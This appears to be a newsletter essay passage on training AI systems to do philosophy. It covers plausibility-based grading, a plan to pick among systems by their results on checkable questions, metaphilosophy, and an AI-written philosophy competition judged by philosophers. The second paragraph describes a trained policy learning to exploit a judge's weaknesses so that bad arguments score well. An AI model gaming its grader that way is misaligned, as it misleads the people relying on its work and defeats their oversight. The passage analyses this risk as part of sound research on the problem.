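A deeper objection is that every grader, human or model, rewards what seems plausible to it. People who start out confused can come to find very different philosophies plausible, depending on what they read first and whom they talk to. Analytic, continental and non-Western traditions have all convinced intelligent people of things that can't all be true. Training a model to be as plausible as possible could therefore lead it to any of several views, with little assurance that the one it reaches is right. It would also make the model's mistakes harder to find, because people look for mistakes by noticing what seems implausible.

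Defenders of such training can reply that there is no alternative, since philosophers also have no test for their ideas except whether they seem right. That is true, but a philosopher judging her own argument is not usually trying to fool herself, while training rewards a policy for any argument the judge scores highly, even a bad one. The danger grows when the policy becomes better at exploiting the judge's weaknesses than the judge is at detecting them.

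One way to reduce this danger is to keep plausibility out of the reward and use it only as a check. Developers would train the model by another method they have independent reason to trust, then ask philosophers to look for mistakes in its work. Since the model never trained on the philosophers' verdicts, it would have had no chance to learn which mistakes they overlook. But if developers keep changing the method until the philosophers approve, they will gradually lose this advantage.

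Under a plan from the philosopher Carl Shulman, which Bentham's Bulldog considers arguably the most promising, developers would build several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways. Some might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and others to simple general principles. The developers would see which system did best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask that system about philosophy.

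Using checkable questions has the advantage that a system can't win by sounding good, but the best methods for those questions may not be the best ones for philosophy. For example, a preference for simple theories has worked well in physics, but it is far from clear that morality is simple. Cooper and colleagues found that extended thinking, which developers train mostly on mathematics and code, barely helped current models judge philosophical critiques.

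Another reader of the newsletter argued that people can judge a system by whether its norms of reasoning are plausible in themselves, as well as by its track record. That seems right. It again relies on people's judgments of plausibility, but about a few general principles instead of thousands of individual essays. People can examine a few principles slowly, and no policy has trained against their verdicts on them.

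In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, the computer engineer Wei Dai discusses whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they automate philosophy. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical questions are and how anyone makes progress on them. Requiring a full solution would probably mean waiting a very long time, but a better account of when philosophers' judgments are reliable would help trainers decide which judgments to reward.

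### A competition judged by philosophers

The ladder assumes that people can recognise philosophy better than their own. To test this, undergraduates, graduate students and professors could rank the same anonymous essays. If the undergraduates ranked the professors' essays as the professors did, that would support the assumption. A second round could use essays by a model trained to impress undergraduates. If the rankings matched in the first round but not in the second, the ability to recognise better philosophy would be real but too fragile to serve as a reward.

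Philosophers are grading AI-written essays in the AI Philosophy Competition, organised by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley. Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic by October 31, 2026. AI had to do most of the work, though some human guidance was allowed, and entrants had to explain how they produced their essays. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and John Hawthorne, and the results are due at the end of January 2027.

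The competition can show how good leading philosophers think the best AI-written philosophy is. It has a $3,000 first prize and a separate $5,000 pool for creative methods, so the entrants' explanations of their methods may be as useful as the essays. For example, if the winners generated many drafts and let a judge model choose among them, that would be some evidence that the judge could recognise good philosophy, but not that it would be safe to use as a training reward.
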